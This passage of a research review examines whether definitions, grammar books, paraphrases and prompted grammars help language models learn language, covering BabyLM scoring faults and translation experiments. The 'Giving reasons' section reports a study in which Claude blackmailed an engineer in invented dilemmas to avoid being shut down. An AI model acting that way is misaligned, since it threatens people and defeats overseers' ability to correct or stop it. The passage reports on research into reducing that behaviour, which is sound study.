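Hu and colleagues, who organised the contest, noticed the problem because many masked models reported EWoK scores of 60 to 70%. After they changed the program to pick at random, most of these models scored between 50 and 60%, and a separate scoring program gave similar results. The fault had no real effect on the submitted BLiMP scores, which the organisers could reproduce with either the old rule or the new one.

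In principle, however, the same fault can distort BLiMP scores. Păpușoi and Nisioi scored sentences by adding up how common their words are, which ignores word order. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 sets, both sentences in a pair contain the same words in a different order, so this method always produces a tie. The method scored 66.3% on all the sets, but 49.8% without those 22. The 2025 scoring program still had the fault, and a dummy model they built that always gave both sentences the same probability scored 100% on it.

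The organisers' results include an entry called DeBaby that scored 74.2 on BLiMP and 63.7 on the supplement. Both scores match the mixture's exactly, so DeBaby is almost certainly the same model. Its corrected EWoK score is 54.3, compared with 70.0 in the preprint. If ties explain the whole difference, the model tied on about 31% of the comparisons, since a tie earned a full point under the old rule and earns half a point on average under the new one. It was right on about 56% of the remaining comparisons, which is not much better than guessing.

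The differences between the EWoK scores in the table are therefore hard to interpret. Adding Wiktionary lowers the score by 4.2 points, which seems to show that the model knows less about the world, but the score would drop by the same amount if the model tied on 8% fewer of the comparisons.

The organisers also give DeBaby a lower GLUE score, 73.7 instead of 77.1, probably because the two averages use different measures for CoLA, a task in which the model judges whether sentences are acceptable. The instructions that BabyLM published with the 2024 tests specify accuracy for most GLUE tasks but a correlation for CoLA, which is usually a much lower number. DeBaby's correlation was 41.8, and replacing it with an accuracy of 79% would raise the average to 77.1. If the team scored all its models in the same way, the comparisons between them are still fair.

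The preprint also swaps the GLUE and EWoK scores of the organisers' baselines. It gives BabyLlama, the better baseline with 10 million words, 50.7 on GLUE and 63.3 on EWoK, while the organisers' table has them the other way round. The mixture's lead over BabyLlama on GLUE is therefore about 10 points on the organisers' scoring, not the 26 the preprint suggests.

### How the entry did in the contest

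DeBaby came second among the 35 models in the Strict-Small track with a corrected average of 66.5, behind GPT-BERT (70.4) and ahead of BabyLlama-2 (64.2). It also beat the organisers' best baseline trained on 100 million words by 2.5 points, rather than the 7.3 reported in the preprint. The result contributed to the favourable estimate for creating a dataset in the regression on the 2024 entries.

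It is less clear that the second place was due to the teaching material. Edman and colleagues attribute their lead over the baselines to short samples, as in 2023. DeBERTa models also generally did well that year, with high average scores and little variation between entries. If the model trained only on ordinary text had lost the same 3.4 points on GLUE as the mixture and got the same corrected EWoK score, its average would have been about 65.1, which would also have beaten BabyLlama-2.

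### What the paraphrases taught

The gain on GLUE is still large, at eight points between two models with the same architecture and settings. One reason to be cautious about it is that Zhang and colleagues took their sentences from MNLI and SNLI, two collections for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI also accounts for two of the eleven scores in BabyLM's version of GLUE.

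The training data also resembles the task in form. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus*, which introduced MNLI, pairs *He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent* with *He saw Jon was asleep*, which follows from it. In another example, the second sentence contradicts the first. A paraphrase follows from its original, and a hard negative often contradicts it, so a model trained on these triplets sees many sentences from a GLUE task together with something close to the right and wrong answers. If the sentences came only from MNLI's training set, as is usual, the model saw no test questions, but it did get practice in a format that most ordinary text lacks.

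The scores on individual GLUE tasks fit this explanation. The table compares DeBaby with two other Strict-Small entries: GPT-BERT, which won, and MLSM, whose overall GLUE score was almost the same as DeBaby's. Each model trains further on the labelled examples before the test.

| GLUE task | Labelled examples | DeBaby | GPT-BERT | MLSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 3,668 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 82.2 |
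| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 363,846 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,702 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 76.4 |
| The same, with other kinds of text (MNLI) | same examples | 77.6 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 104,743 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,490 | 69.8 | 64.0 | 60.4 |
| Average of these six | | 81.5 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
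| Average of the other five tasks | | 64.4 | 70.4 | 67.6 |

DeBaby matched the winner on the six tasks that involve judging how two sentences are related. On the other five, which include judging whether a sentence is acceptable and answering questions about a passage, it scored six points below the winner and three below MLSM. The paraphrases seem to have improved the model's ability to compare sentences more than its general understanding of English.

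DeBaby leads MLSM most clearly on MRPC and RTE, by about nine points each. Both tasks have only a few thousand labelled examples. This makes sense if pretraining on paraphrases gives a model a head start, because on tasks with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples the other models would learn the same skill anyway. The evidence is only suggestive, since the three models also differ in architecture and RTE has 139 test items, so DeBaby's lead there is 13 correct answers.

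Part of the gain could also come from using ChatGPT to write the paraphrases. ChatGPT had trained on far more text than any child or BabyLM entry, and its sentences are tidier than transcripts and subtitles. Feng's RoBERTa model also did much better after training on GPT-4 conversations that contained no paraphrases. A researcher could separate the effect of paraphrasing from the effect of ChatGPT's writing by training a model on unrelated ChatGPT sentences.

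An easy but partial check on the overlap with MNLI would be to train a model on the second dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, for which ChatGPT wrote the original sentences as well as the two variations. That model would see paraphrases and hard negatives but no sentences from MNLI or SNLI. If its GLUE score stayed near 77, the overlap would not matter much.

The short samples probably made the paraphrases more useful. The example triplet above has 35 words, so all three sentences fit into one sample of 64 tokens. If the program hides *instructions* in the paraphrase, the model can find the word in the original sentence, and if it hides *detail*, the word *minutely* is a clue. To predict a hidden word, the model then has to match different ways of saying the same thing. Neighbouring sentences in an ordinary book rarely repeat each other so closely.

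Whether paraphrases belong to second-language teaching is also debatable. Students do practise saying things in several ways, but Edman and colleagues concede that paraphrasing has fewer obvious parallels in language classes than definitions and grammar do. Parents constantly reword what they say to toddlers, so the first two sentences of a triplet resemble a short variation set. The experiment set out to abandon child-like training, yet its most successful training material resembles what children hear at home. Haga's team had also found a gain on GLUE from rewordings, though a smaller one.

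### What the grammar books taught

The grammar books raised the BLiMP score from 74.2 to 75.4. Even if that difference is not due to chance, the model may not have learned from the rules. Edman and colleagues suggest that the example sentences caused the gain. Many BLiMP sentences are grammatical but odd, because a program assembled them from templates, and grammar books are full of correct sentences that nobody would say in conversation. A model trained on such sentences would assign higher probabilities to the correct ones in BLiMP.

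This would also explain why the sentences by GPT-4o mini, which resemble natural English, helped less, adding only 0.5 points. The explanation is still a guess, and the team says the books may instead have helped by making the text more varied. They expect that more grammar books would raise BLiMP scores further but lower scores on GLUE and EWoK.

The books probably also replaced other text, because the team had to make room for them if the mixture already filled its 10 million words. Losing some paraphrases would by itself lower the GLUE score, so the 2.4-point drop may come from having fewer paraphrases rather than from the grammar.

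Wiktionary may have failed because it covers many rare words and rare senses, while the organisers remove every test item with a word that is rare in the official corpus. A model therefore gets no credit for learning what an obscure word means. The team itself attributes the failure to the format of dictionary entries, which differs too much from the sentences in the tests.

### Whether an untrained model can read a lesson

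The main objection to this approach is that second-language students already have a language in which to read the rules. According to *Dango* (2026), many researchers who simulate second-language learning therefore train a network on one language and then on another. In *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023), models that had first trained on another language were generally better at English grammar than models that had not. They had also trained on more text, so the first language may not fully explain the difference. Edman's models were not trained on another language first.

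The rule *an adjective comes before its noun* saves a student work because the student already knows which words are adjectives. To an untrained model, the rule is a series of unknown symbols. If the program hides *noun*, the model learns that this word is likely after *its* in a certain kind of book. To benefit from the rule, the model would have to connect *adjective* with words such as *red*, and then lower the probability of *a car red*, which contains neither *adjective* nor *noun*. Predicting the hidden word does not require either step.

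The objection undermines the reason to expect explicit instruction to be efficient. One rule can replace dozens of examples only for a learner who understands the rule. Every page of rules also leaves less room in the 10 million words for the ordinary sentences the model needs first.

Explanations that are meaningless to the model at the start of training may become useful later. After ten of the 50 passes, the model has processed 100 million words and still has 40 passes through the grammar books ahead. But this assumes that once a model knows enough English, it can use an explanation to change how it processes other sentences. When Hu and colleagues gave their baseline models a few solved examples of a GLUE task in the prompt, the models often scored no better than chance, so a model may need far more than 100 million words before explanations help.

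Another reply is that a trainer could use ordinary English first and introduce grammar books later, as schools do with children who already speak the language. The model would then have something like a first language, but it would be the same one the lessons describe, so this would not be a second-language course. It would still be a fairer test of explicit instruction than mixing the books in from the start.

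The grammar questions for the decoder offer a way around the objection because they put the instruction into the training task rather than into text the model must read. A model can learn which words count as plural nouns from labelled examples without understanding the phrase *plural noun*, much as it learns the labels in GLUE. The labels contain linguists' knowledge, and the network learns it directly as training corrects its errors.

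The questions lowered the BLiMP score from 74.2 to 71.5. The team's explanation is that BLiMP depends on the probabilities the model gives to words, and a network estimates these less well when it has to do two tasks at once. This does not fit the result for the model that wrote definitions, which had the highest BLiMP score, 75.7. A simpler explanation is that the grammar answers were often wrong. In the sentence about the engineers, the decoder had to learn that *it*, a word that does not appear in the sentence, was an object pronoun, and more than a quarter of the notions GPT-4o mini found there were mistakes. Labels from trained linguists, or from software built to analyse sentences, would test the idea better.

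## Other training experiments with definitions, rules, translations and rewordings

Edman's team tested definitions, grammar books and paraphrases on models that had to learn English from the same 10 million words. Most other researchers have given explicit material to models that already knew a language, which avoids the objection that a beginner cannot understand lessons written in the language it is learning. Few of these experiments tested grammar. The exceptions are the studies of second languages and, in part, a study of dictionary definitions. Experiments with rewordings mostly test whether a model can recall facts, and experiments with descriptions mostly test how it behaves.

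### Dictionary definitions

In *Dict-BERT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model from scratch on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Whenever a rare word appeared in a passage, they added its Wiktionary definition at the end. They defined rare words as the least frequent words that together make up 10% of the text, which came to about 78% of the 504,812 distinct words.

Besides predicting hidden words as usual, the model had to match each rare word with its own definition. In another task, it had to distinguish the definitions that belonged to the passage from definitions of random words. To do well on these tasks, a model has to connect a definition with a use of the word, rather than treat the definition as one more sentence to complete.

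The table gives scores on GLUE and on two of its eight tasks, each averaged over five runs.

| When the model got definitions | GLUE average | Is a sentence acceptable? (CoLA) | Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.7 | 58.9 | 68.7 |
| Only in fine-tuning | 82.5 | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| Only in pretraining | 83.7 | 60.4 | 73.9 |
| In both | 83.8 | 61.7 | 72.9 |

Definitions supplied during fine-tuning did not help a model that had not been pretrained with them. Pretraining with definitions helped even when fine-tuning had none, so the benefit came from changes to the model's parameters. About three quarters of the overall gain came from the two tasks in the table. The gain on CoLA is the only evidence here that definitions help with grammar, and it is indirect because every model also trained on labelled acceptability judgements. On eight tasks with specialised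 text, such as chemistry papers, definitions raised BERT's average score by only 0.5 points.

Edman's models did not benefit from Wiktionary, and several things might explain why their results differed from Yu's. Edman's models read dictionary entries as separate texts, whereas Yu's model saw each definition next to a sentence that used the word. Yu's model was also trained on billions of words of ordinary English and tested on the full GLUE tests, including rare words.

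Later work has asked models to write definitions. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) reports that, in every language studied, fine-tuning on dictionaries made models worse at defining words with a single sense. The paper suggests that the models learned the style of dictionary entries without getting better at recalling what words mean. For one model trained on entries with example sentences, the BLEU score fell from 21.98 to 0.87 when the examples were missing. BLEU measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

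### English for models with another first language

Miyu Oba and colleagues, in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English sentences from Tatoeba, a collection of sentences with translations for language learners. The models learned to predict hidden words, as BERT does. The team tried three ways of presenting the English and tested the models on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%.

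| What came with each English sentence | French first | German first | Russian first | Japanese first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence in the first language | 52.0 | 57.6 | 51.2 | 52.5 |
| Its translation | 51.1 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Its translation on every other pass, nothing on the rest | 58.0 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Translations gave the lowest score with all four first languages. If the program hides *dog* in an English sentence and the French version contains *chien*, the model can fill the blank from vocabulary alone, so it gets little practice with English word order or agreement. Haga's models may have taken the same shortcut when they read runs of rephrased sentences intact, since their BLiMP scores fell too. Passes with English alone remove the shortcut and resemble the test, which presents one English sentence at a time. The team did not train a model on English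 without companion sentences, so it is unclear whether translations add anything to plain English text.

All these scores are low, and large improvements appeared only after 50 to 100 passes through the English sentences. To measure how much the first language contributed, Oba's team also trained models on the bilingual text alone. Starting with French or German raised the BLiMP average by just over 5 points, Japanese by 1.5 and Russian by 0.7. Repeated runs typically differed by 1.2 points, so the Japanese and Russian gains may be due to chance. The first language helped mainly with word forms and sentence structure, but starting with German lowered the score on English irregular forms by 11.5 points.

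None of these models got explanations. Shiho Matta and colleagues came closer to a language course with *Dango*, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that first trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. Supposedly Japanese web pages contain a lot of English, including whole documents with translations, so they filtered the text and discarded about 30% of the documents. On an English grammar test similar to BLiMP, a model trained on the unfiltered text reached 91.7%, while Dango stayed near 65%. Matta and colleagues suspect that English in the training text also affected earlier work, including Oba's, which took its first languages from the web too.

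Dango then trained on 8,938 English lessons written by GPT-5.2, each about one word from a vocabulary list for Japanese learners. Each lesson explains the word in Japanese, gives an English sentence with its translation, and comments in Japanese on grammar or usage. After the beginner lessons, Dango translated new beginner sentences into English with a BLEU score of 31.7, which was 37.2 points lower than the score of a same-sized model whose first training stage was roughly half English. More advanced lessons also improved Dango's translation of easier sentences, by 12.5 points at the intermediate level.

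Dango was meant to write English as a Japanese learner does, and it largely did. It made mistakes with articles, prepositions and tenses, and sometimes translated Japanese expressions word for word. Matta's team had another model count errors in seven areas of grammar, both for Dango and for the model trained on unfiltered text. Dango's distribution of errors was closer to the one in Japanese learners' essays. It was slightly closer still to that of Korean learners, whose first language is similar in structure to Japanese.

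Dango could read its explanations, unlike Edman's models at first. But every model that Matta's team trained for these comparisons got the same lessons, so the comparisons do not show whether the Japanese explanations taught Dango anything beyond what it learned from the English sentences and their translations.

### Translation with a teacher's hints

Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026), in *Lius*, compared training with and without added teaching material. The task was to translate Indonesian, which the models had already learned, into Kupang Malay, a creole spoken by about 5.3 million people in and around western Timor. The design drew on Direct Instruction, a method in which teachers present material explicitly and systematically. It also drew on Krashen, which is odd, given his view that conscious learning never turns into acquired knowledge.

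For each Indonesian sentence, software picked out a key word and looked it up in a dictionary of about 3,200 entries. It then wrote four prompts asking for the same translation, each with a different hint:

- sentences in Kupang Malay that use the word
- words with related meanings and their Indonesian equivalents
- words that sound similar
- related words sorted into labelled groups

After ordinary training, the largest model had a BLEU score of 8.97. Training with any one kind of hint raised it to between 9.21 and 9.47, and training with all four raised it to 12.99. Repetition is a simpler explanation for the larger gain than the teaching theory, because using four prompts for each of the 53,217 sentence pairs (212,868 examples in total) showed the model every correct translation four times. Repeating the ordinary prompt four times would have been a fairer comparison. The hints are also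 mostly about vocabulary, so even a real benefit from them would be little evidence about teaching grammar.

### Facts in one wording and in several

The clearest evidence on rewording comes from an experiment with invented biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each biography stated these facts in six sentences, such as *She had a professional role at Meta Platforms*. They pretrained GPT-2-type models on the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them the same questions about the other half.

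| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| One, repeated with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The models trained on single biographies memorised them almost perfectly but could not answer the questions. Even a model with 682 million parameters failed after 1,350 passes through the text.

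To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal numbers at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned to predict the employer from the name, birth date, town, university and subject together, and a question that gives only the name lacks the other cues. In line with this, the one fact the model could often retrieve, 33% of the time, was the birth date, which always came straight after the name.

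When the order of the facts changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only cue that always comes before the employer, so the model learns to link the two. With five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts immediately after the name with almost perfect accuracy. Rewording the biographies of some people also made facts about the others easier to retrieve. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that small models trained on the same kind of biographies store facts in much the same way as large ones, so the result is probably not specific to the toy setting.

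Mixing question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining text also worked. Even with only one biography per person, a model that had seen questions about half the people from the start of pretraining correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should reword important training text and include questions early, because fine-tuning afterwards is often too late. The rewording does not need a capable model, since even shuffling the sentences helps.

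This mechanism probably does not explain the gain from paraphrases in Edman's experiment, which more likely came from practice in comparing sentences. Edman's team used BERT-type models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of this type could not retrieve facts from the biographies, however much they reworded the biographies, unless a fact was a single word or several independent words.

There is less evidence about the effect of textbook-style text. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 BabyLM contest, was trained partly on such material but also did well when trained without it.

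### From a description to the behaviour

Language models have much more trouble following a grammar rule in new sentences than recalling it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers every question in German. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of their answers. Then they asked it to answer an English question as Pangolin, without mentioning German.

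Before this training, GPT-3 behaved as described 2% of the time. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it did so at most 6% of the time, which may be no real improvement. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it reached 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to recite a description when asked a new question, but they improved less at acting on it. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two statements from its training, the best score was 9%.

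The descriptions in these experiments covered behavior that GPT-3 was already capable of. For example, it could write German before it was trained on the descriptions of Pangolin. A rule about a construction that a model has not yet learned would have to teach it a new skill, which is harder than bringing out an existing one.

A description can also make later practice more productive. In another of Berglund's experiments, a smaller model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten for writing in German, though nobody told it about the reward for German. After 500 updates, a model that had trained on the description of Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time. A model that had trained on everything except the Pangolin descriptions never found the reward for German. This is similar to Nick Ellis's view that a rule helps people by leading them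 to notice a form or try it out.

Descriptions have little effect when the examples suggest the opposite. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a chatbot on conversations in which it gave advice about broken objects but refused questions about body parts. The training text also included statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts absent from the conversations. These statements multiplied the odds of an answer by about 1.8, which turns a 1% chance into just under 2% (Meinke and Evans put it at 3%). In a similar task, the effect grew surprisingly little from models with 330 million parameters to models with 175 billion. Grammar books usually agree with the sentences around them, so this is a harder test than a grammar lesson would be.

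### Giving reasons

Examples that include reasons can work far better than examples alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude, Anthropic's model, from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three such tests.

| Further training | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct |
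|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the most efficient training material, although it resembled the test least, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The advice also did best on a broader check for misconduct, to which training on near-copies of the test did not generalize well. But the advice consists of model answers, so this part of the study compares examples with and without reasons and does not test pure description.

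Kutasov's team tested something closer to description by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. A model recalled the same content more easily after training on it as documents than as conversations. The stories both show and explain good behaviour, so the drop in blackmail does not isolate the effect of stated principles. The team's impression is that teaching principles together with examples works best.

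### Rules without examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained open models from outside the large companies and separated rules from examples more strictly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model assigns crews to trading voyages under an invented charter. For instance, a crew that has already made three voyages in a week does not qualify for another. The group first trained the models on documents about the whole charter, then on examples that involved five of its seven rules.

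All the models learned the five rules from the examples, including those that had never read about the charter. For the two rules without examples, reading the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Some of the documents showed those two rules in use. When the researchers replaced those documents with the same amount of plain description, the gain shrank in both models.

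A few contrary examples could also undo the documents' effect. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, one model followed it in 90% of the cases where another crew was cheaper. That rate fell to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 later training examples favoured the cheaper crew. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, much as a pupil can state the rule for *-s* and still say *she run*.

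Baines and colleagues ran another experiment, closer to grammar. They invented a dialect of the programming language Python with eight rules, one of which is that every line ends with two semicolons. Models read documents about the rules, up to 200 million tokens for the largest model, and then trained on example programs that used only four of them. At every model size, the models followed those four rules more and more often and the other four less often. One possible reason is that a model treats the absence of a form from the examples as evidence against it, as an English speaker does with *goed*.

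Some rules may be hard to learn from explicit statements. Baines and colleagues cite work by Harry Mayne and others in which models failed to learn the negations in their training documents. Many grammar rules are negative, including the earlier example that *donate* never takes the recipient straight after the verb. A model that missed the *never* would learn the opposite of the rule.

Trainers can instead use a rule to create practice material. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) extracts rules from grammar books and uses them to generate sentences for fine-tuning translation models. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) trains models on documents that require a word form not shown in them. For example, a document might show the Quechua words *wasikuna* ("houses") and *wasipi* ("in the house"), and the model must combine their endings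 to write *wasikunapi* ("in the houses") instead of copying one of the words shown.

Models that continued training on ordinary text mostly kept copying. With the practice documents, the probability of copying fell from 0.82 to near zero within 50 million tokens, and by the end of training the models nearly always wrote the right form. Their predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. In one version of the documents, the combination of endings that the model had to produce already appeared on another word, so the model never practised building a combination it had not seen. This version also taught the models to write missing forms on most prompts. They seem to have learned a general habit of working out the answer from the text they were given, without being told a rule.

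## Experiments that give a model a grammar book in the prompt

A model that is trained on a grammar book during pretraining has to learn to read English and learn the grammar at the same time. Researchers can avoid that problem by putting the book in the prompt, the text a user gives to a trained model. The model already knows English, so it can read an English description of a language it has never seen and then translate a sentence. Its parameters stay fixed, so the next request has to include the book again.

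A model with a grammar book in its prompt is in much the same position as an adult with a textbook. Success would not prove that the same pages help in pretraining, where reading a rule only shifts the parameters slightly. Failure would be more informative, because if a fluent model cannot use a rule in its prompt, a model still learning to read probably cannot either.

### Kalamang from one book

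Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence on the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. The linguist Eline Visser has written a 500-page grammar of the language. Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues built a test around the book, in which a model translates short sentences between English and Kalamang. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that the model gets the grammar, a word list and 375 translated sentences.

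chrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer's team reached 45.8 with a model that could not fit the whole book in its prompt, and a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book, then scored 59.1.

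Gemini's lead over the linguist means little, because the test has only 50 sentences in each direction, and when Shaw's team repeated the experiment with another model, the scores had a standard deviation of about three points. The more important question is whether the model learned from the explanations in Visser's grammar or only from its more than 1,000 translated example sentences.

### Explanations against examples

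Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book into its translated examples and word pairs, about 18,000 words, and its explanations, about 81,000 words. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, one part, both or neither. They did the same with grammars of Nepali and Guarani, languages the model already knew to some extent. The table gives the model's scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

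| Prompt | Into Kalamang | From Kalamang | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No book | 11.0 | 12.7 | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |

The explanations alone roughly doubled the Kalamang scores, but a plain list of about 9,000 words scored higher, at 29.1 into Kalamang and 27.9 from it. For Nepali, nothing in the prompt made much difference. For Guarani, the explanations lowered the scores by about seven points.

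In translation into Kalamang, the whole book beat its examples alone by 3.6 points, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book scored about as well as its vocabulary would predict. When they laid out the examples more neatly, with a gloss for each sentence, the book's lead shrank to 0.7 points. They concluded that the explanations add no significant advantage.

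Glosses complicate that conclusion because they are a kind of explicit instruction. A gloss labels each part of a word. The book glosses *sor=at*, for example, as "fish" plus an object marker. Translation into Kalamang scored 33.7 when the prompt included translated sentences with glosses, and 26.6 when it included the same sentences without them. Some of that gain must come from vocabulary, since a gloss also translates each word. Still, the experiment is better evidence against long prose explanations than against all explicit grammar instruction.

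The score also gives grammar little weight, because a translation with the right words and the wrong endings still shares most of its characters with the reference. Aycock's team therefore tried a task that depends more on grammar, telling a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words rearranged. Prompting with the whole book again worked no better than prompting with only its examples. The best prompt combined the examples with a list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, taken from a linguistic database. It scored up to three points higher than the examples alone.

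To compare prompting with training, Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but only 28.6 translating from Kalamang.

Other groups have found the same pattern. Shaw and colleagues report that Hus and Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, and in all but three cases it did better with just a dictionary and translated sentences than when the full grammar book was added. In Shaw and colleagues' own Kalamang test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with translated sentences alone, and 58.2 with both.

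They then tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria, and had native speakers translate new test sentences. A linguist who knew no Kanuri translated 102 of these with a dictionary and the same 373-page grammar, and got a chrF score of 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's translated sentences. Native speakers also rated how natural the translations sounded, with 100 meaning as natural as a native speaker's. The linguist scored 11.5, and the model scored 8.7 with the whole grammar and 15.4 with only the translated sentences.

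All three were poor, and the differences are mostly within the margin of error. One linguist is a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the problem is the book. Visser's grammar and the Kanuri grammar describe a language for other linguists and were not written as courses. A student with only a reference grammar would also struggle to translate medical advice on the first day.

### Languages made with a cipher

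Results on real languages are hard to interpret, because a model may know more about a language or its relatives than researchers realise. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by making new languages out of French and Latin. Their cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so words look unfamiliar but endings stay regular. In one language, the French *tuyau* ("pipe") becomes *àknîyhn* and *tuyaux* ("pipes") becomes *àknîyhnœz*. They took the grammar from Wikipedia's pages on French and Latin. For some of the French items, they also reversed the order of the letters in each sentence, which turns suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match.

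The test covers 14 grammatical patterns, ten from French and four from Latin, with 100 phrases or sentences for each. Every one of the 1,400 items has its own cipher, so the model faces a new language each time. Each item came with one of three prompts:

- dictionary entries for the words it needs
- the same entries and the relevant parts of the grammar book, including its translated examples
- the same entries and only the translated examples

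Marmonier and colleagues also varied the direction of translation and whether the model could reason step by step before answering. These choices give 12 versions of each item. They count 24, or 33,600 items in all, perhaps because they ran each version on two models.

In one of their training items, the model has to translate *the confessions* into Biruméolébu, a disguised form of French.

1. The dictionary gives *dusémép* for *confession* and says that it is masculine.
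2. According to the grammar, most nouns add *-v* in the plural, but nouns ending in *-dup* or *-mép* add *-ri*, with four exceptions.
3. *Dusémép* ends in *-mép* and is not one of the exceptions, so its plural is *dusémépri*.
4. The article for plural nouns is *nmév*, and it comes before the noun.
5. The answer is *nmév dusémépri*, which stands for the French *les aveux*.

The dictionary alone does not give the plural or the article. The translated examples show the article but are misleading about the plural. They include *fmépri* ("games"), but also *xomépv* ("tires"), which is one of the exceptions, and regular plurals such as *zudurèvkov* ("houses"). Someone who had seen only these examples might reasonably guess *dusémépv*. One sentence of the grammar is enough to determine the correct plural.

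The comparison is slightly biased toward the grammar, which gives both *fmép* and *fmépri*. The list of examples, judging by the one the paper prints, gives only the plural. Some of the grammar's advantage may therefore come from showing more word forms.

The table shows the percentage of translations into the invented languages that GPT-4o mini got right when it reasoned step by step. With only the dictionary, it scored zero on every pattern.

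| Pattern | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar | Dictionary and grammar, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verbs | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verbs with plural nouns | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Phrases like *the crosses that we chose* | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin sentences, average of four patterns | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
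| Average of all 14 patterns | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The first two columns are clear evidence that a model can use explanations. They do not really contradict Aycock's results, because the dictionary supplied every word and a translation generally had to match exactly, so the score depended almost entirely on grammar. The exceptions were that a translation whose only mistake was a French adjective on the wrong side of its noun earned half a point, and that word order did not count in the Latin-based languages. Translation into English was easier. With step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 32.4% with the grammar, 22.8% with the examples and 2.4% with the dictionary alone.

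However, this ability disappears quickly as rules accumulate. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so a phrase with a feminine adjective requires changing the masculine form to the feminine before forming the plural. This extra step cut the score from 31% to 3%.

### Teaching a model to use a grammar

Marmonier's team then fine-tuned the model on about 5,100 examples, most of which spelled out reasoning like the five steps above. Each example used a new cipher and a paraphrased grammar, so the model could not memorise any one language. All the examples came from French, and the team kept Latin for the test.

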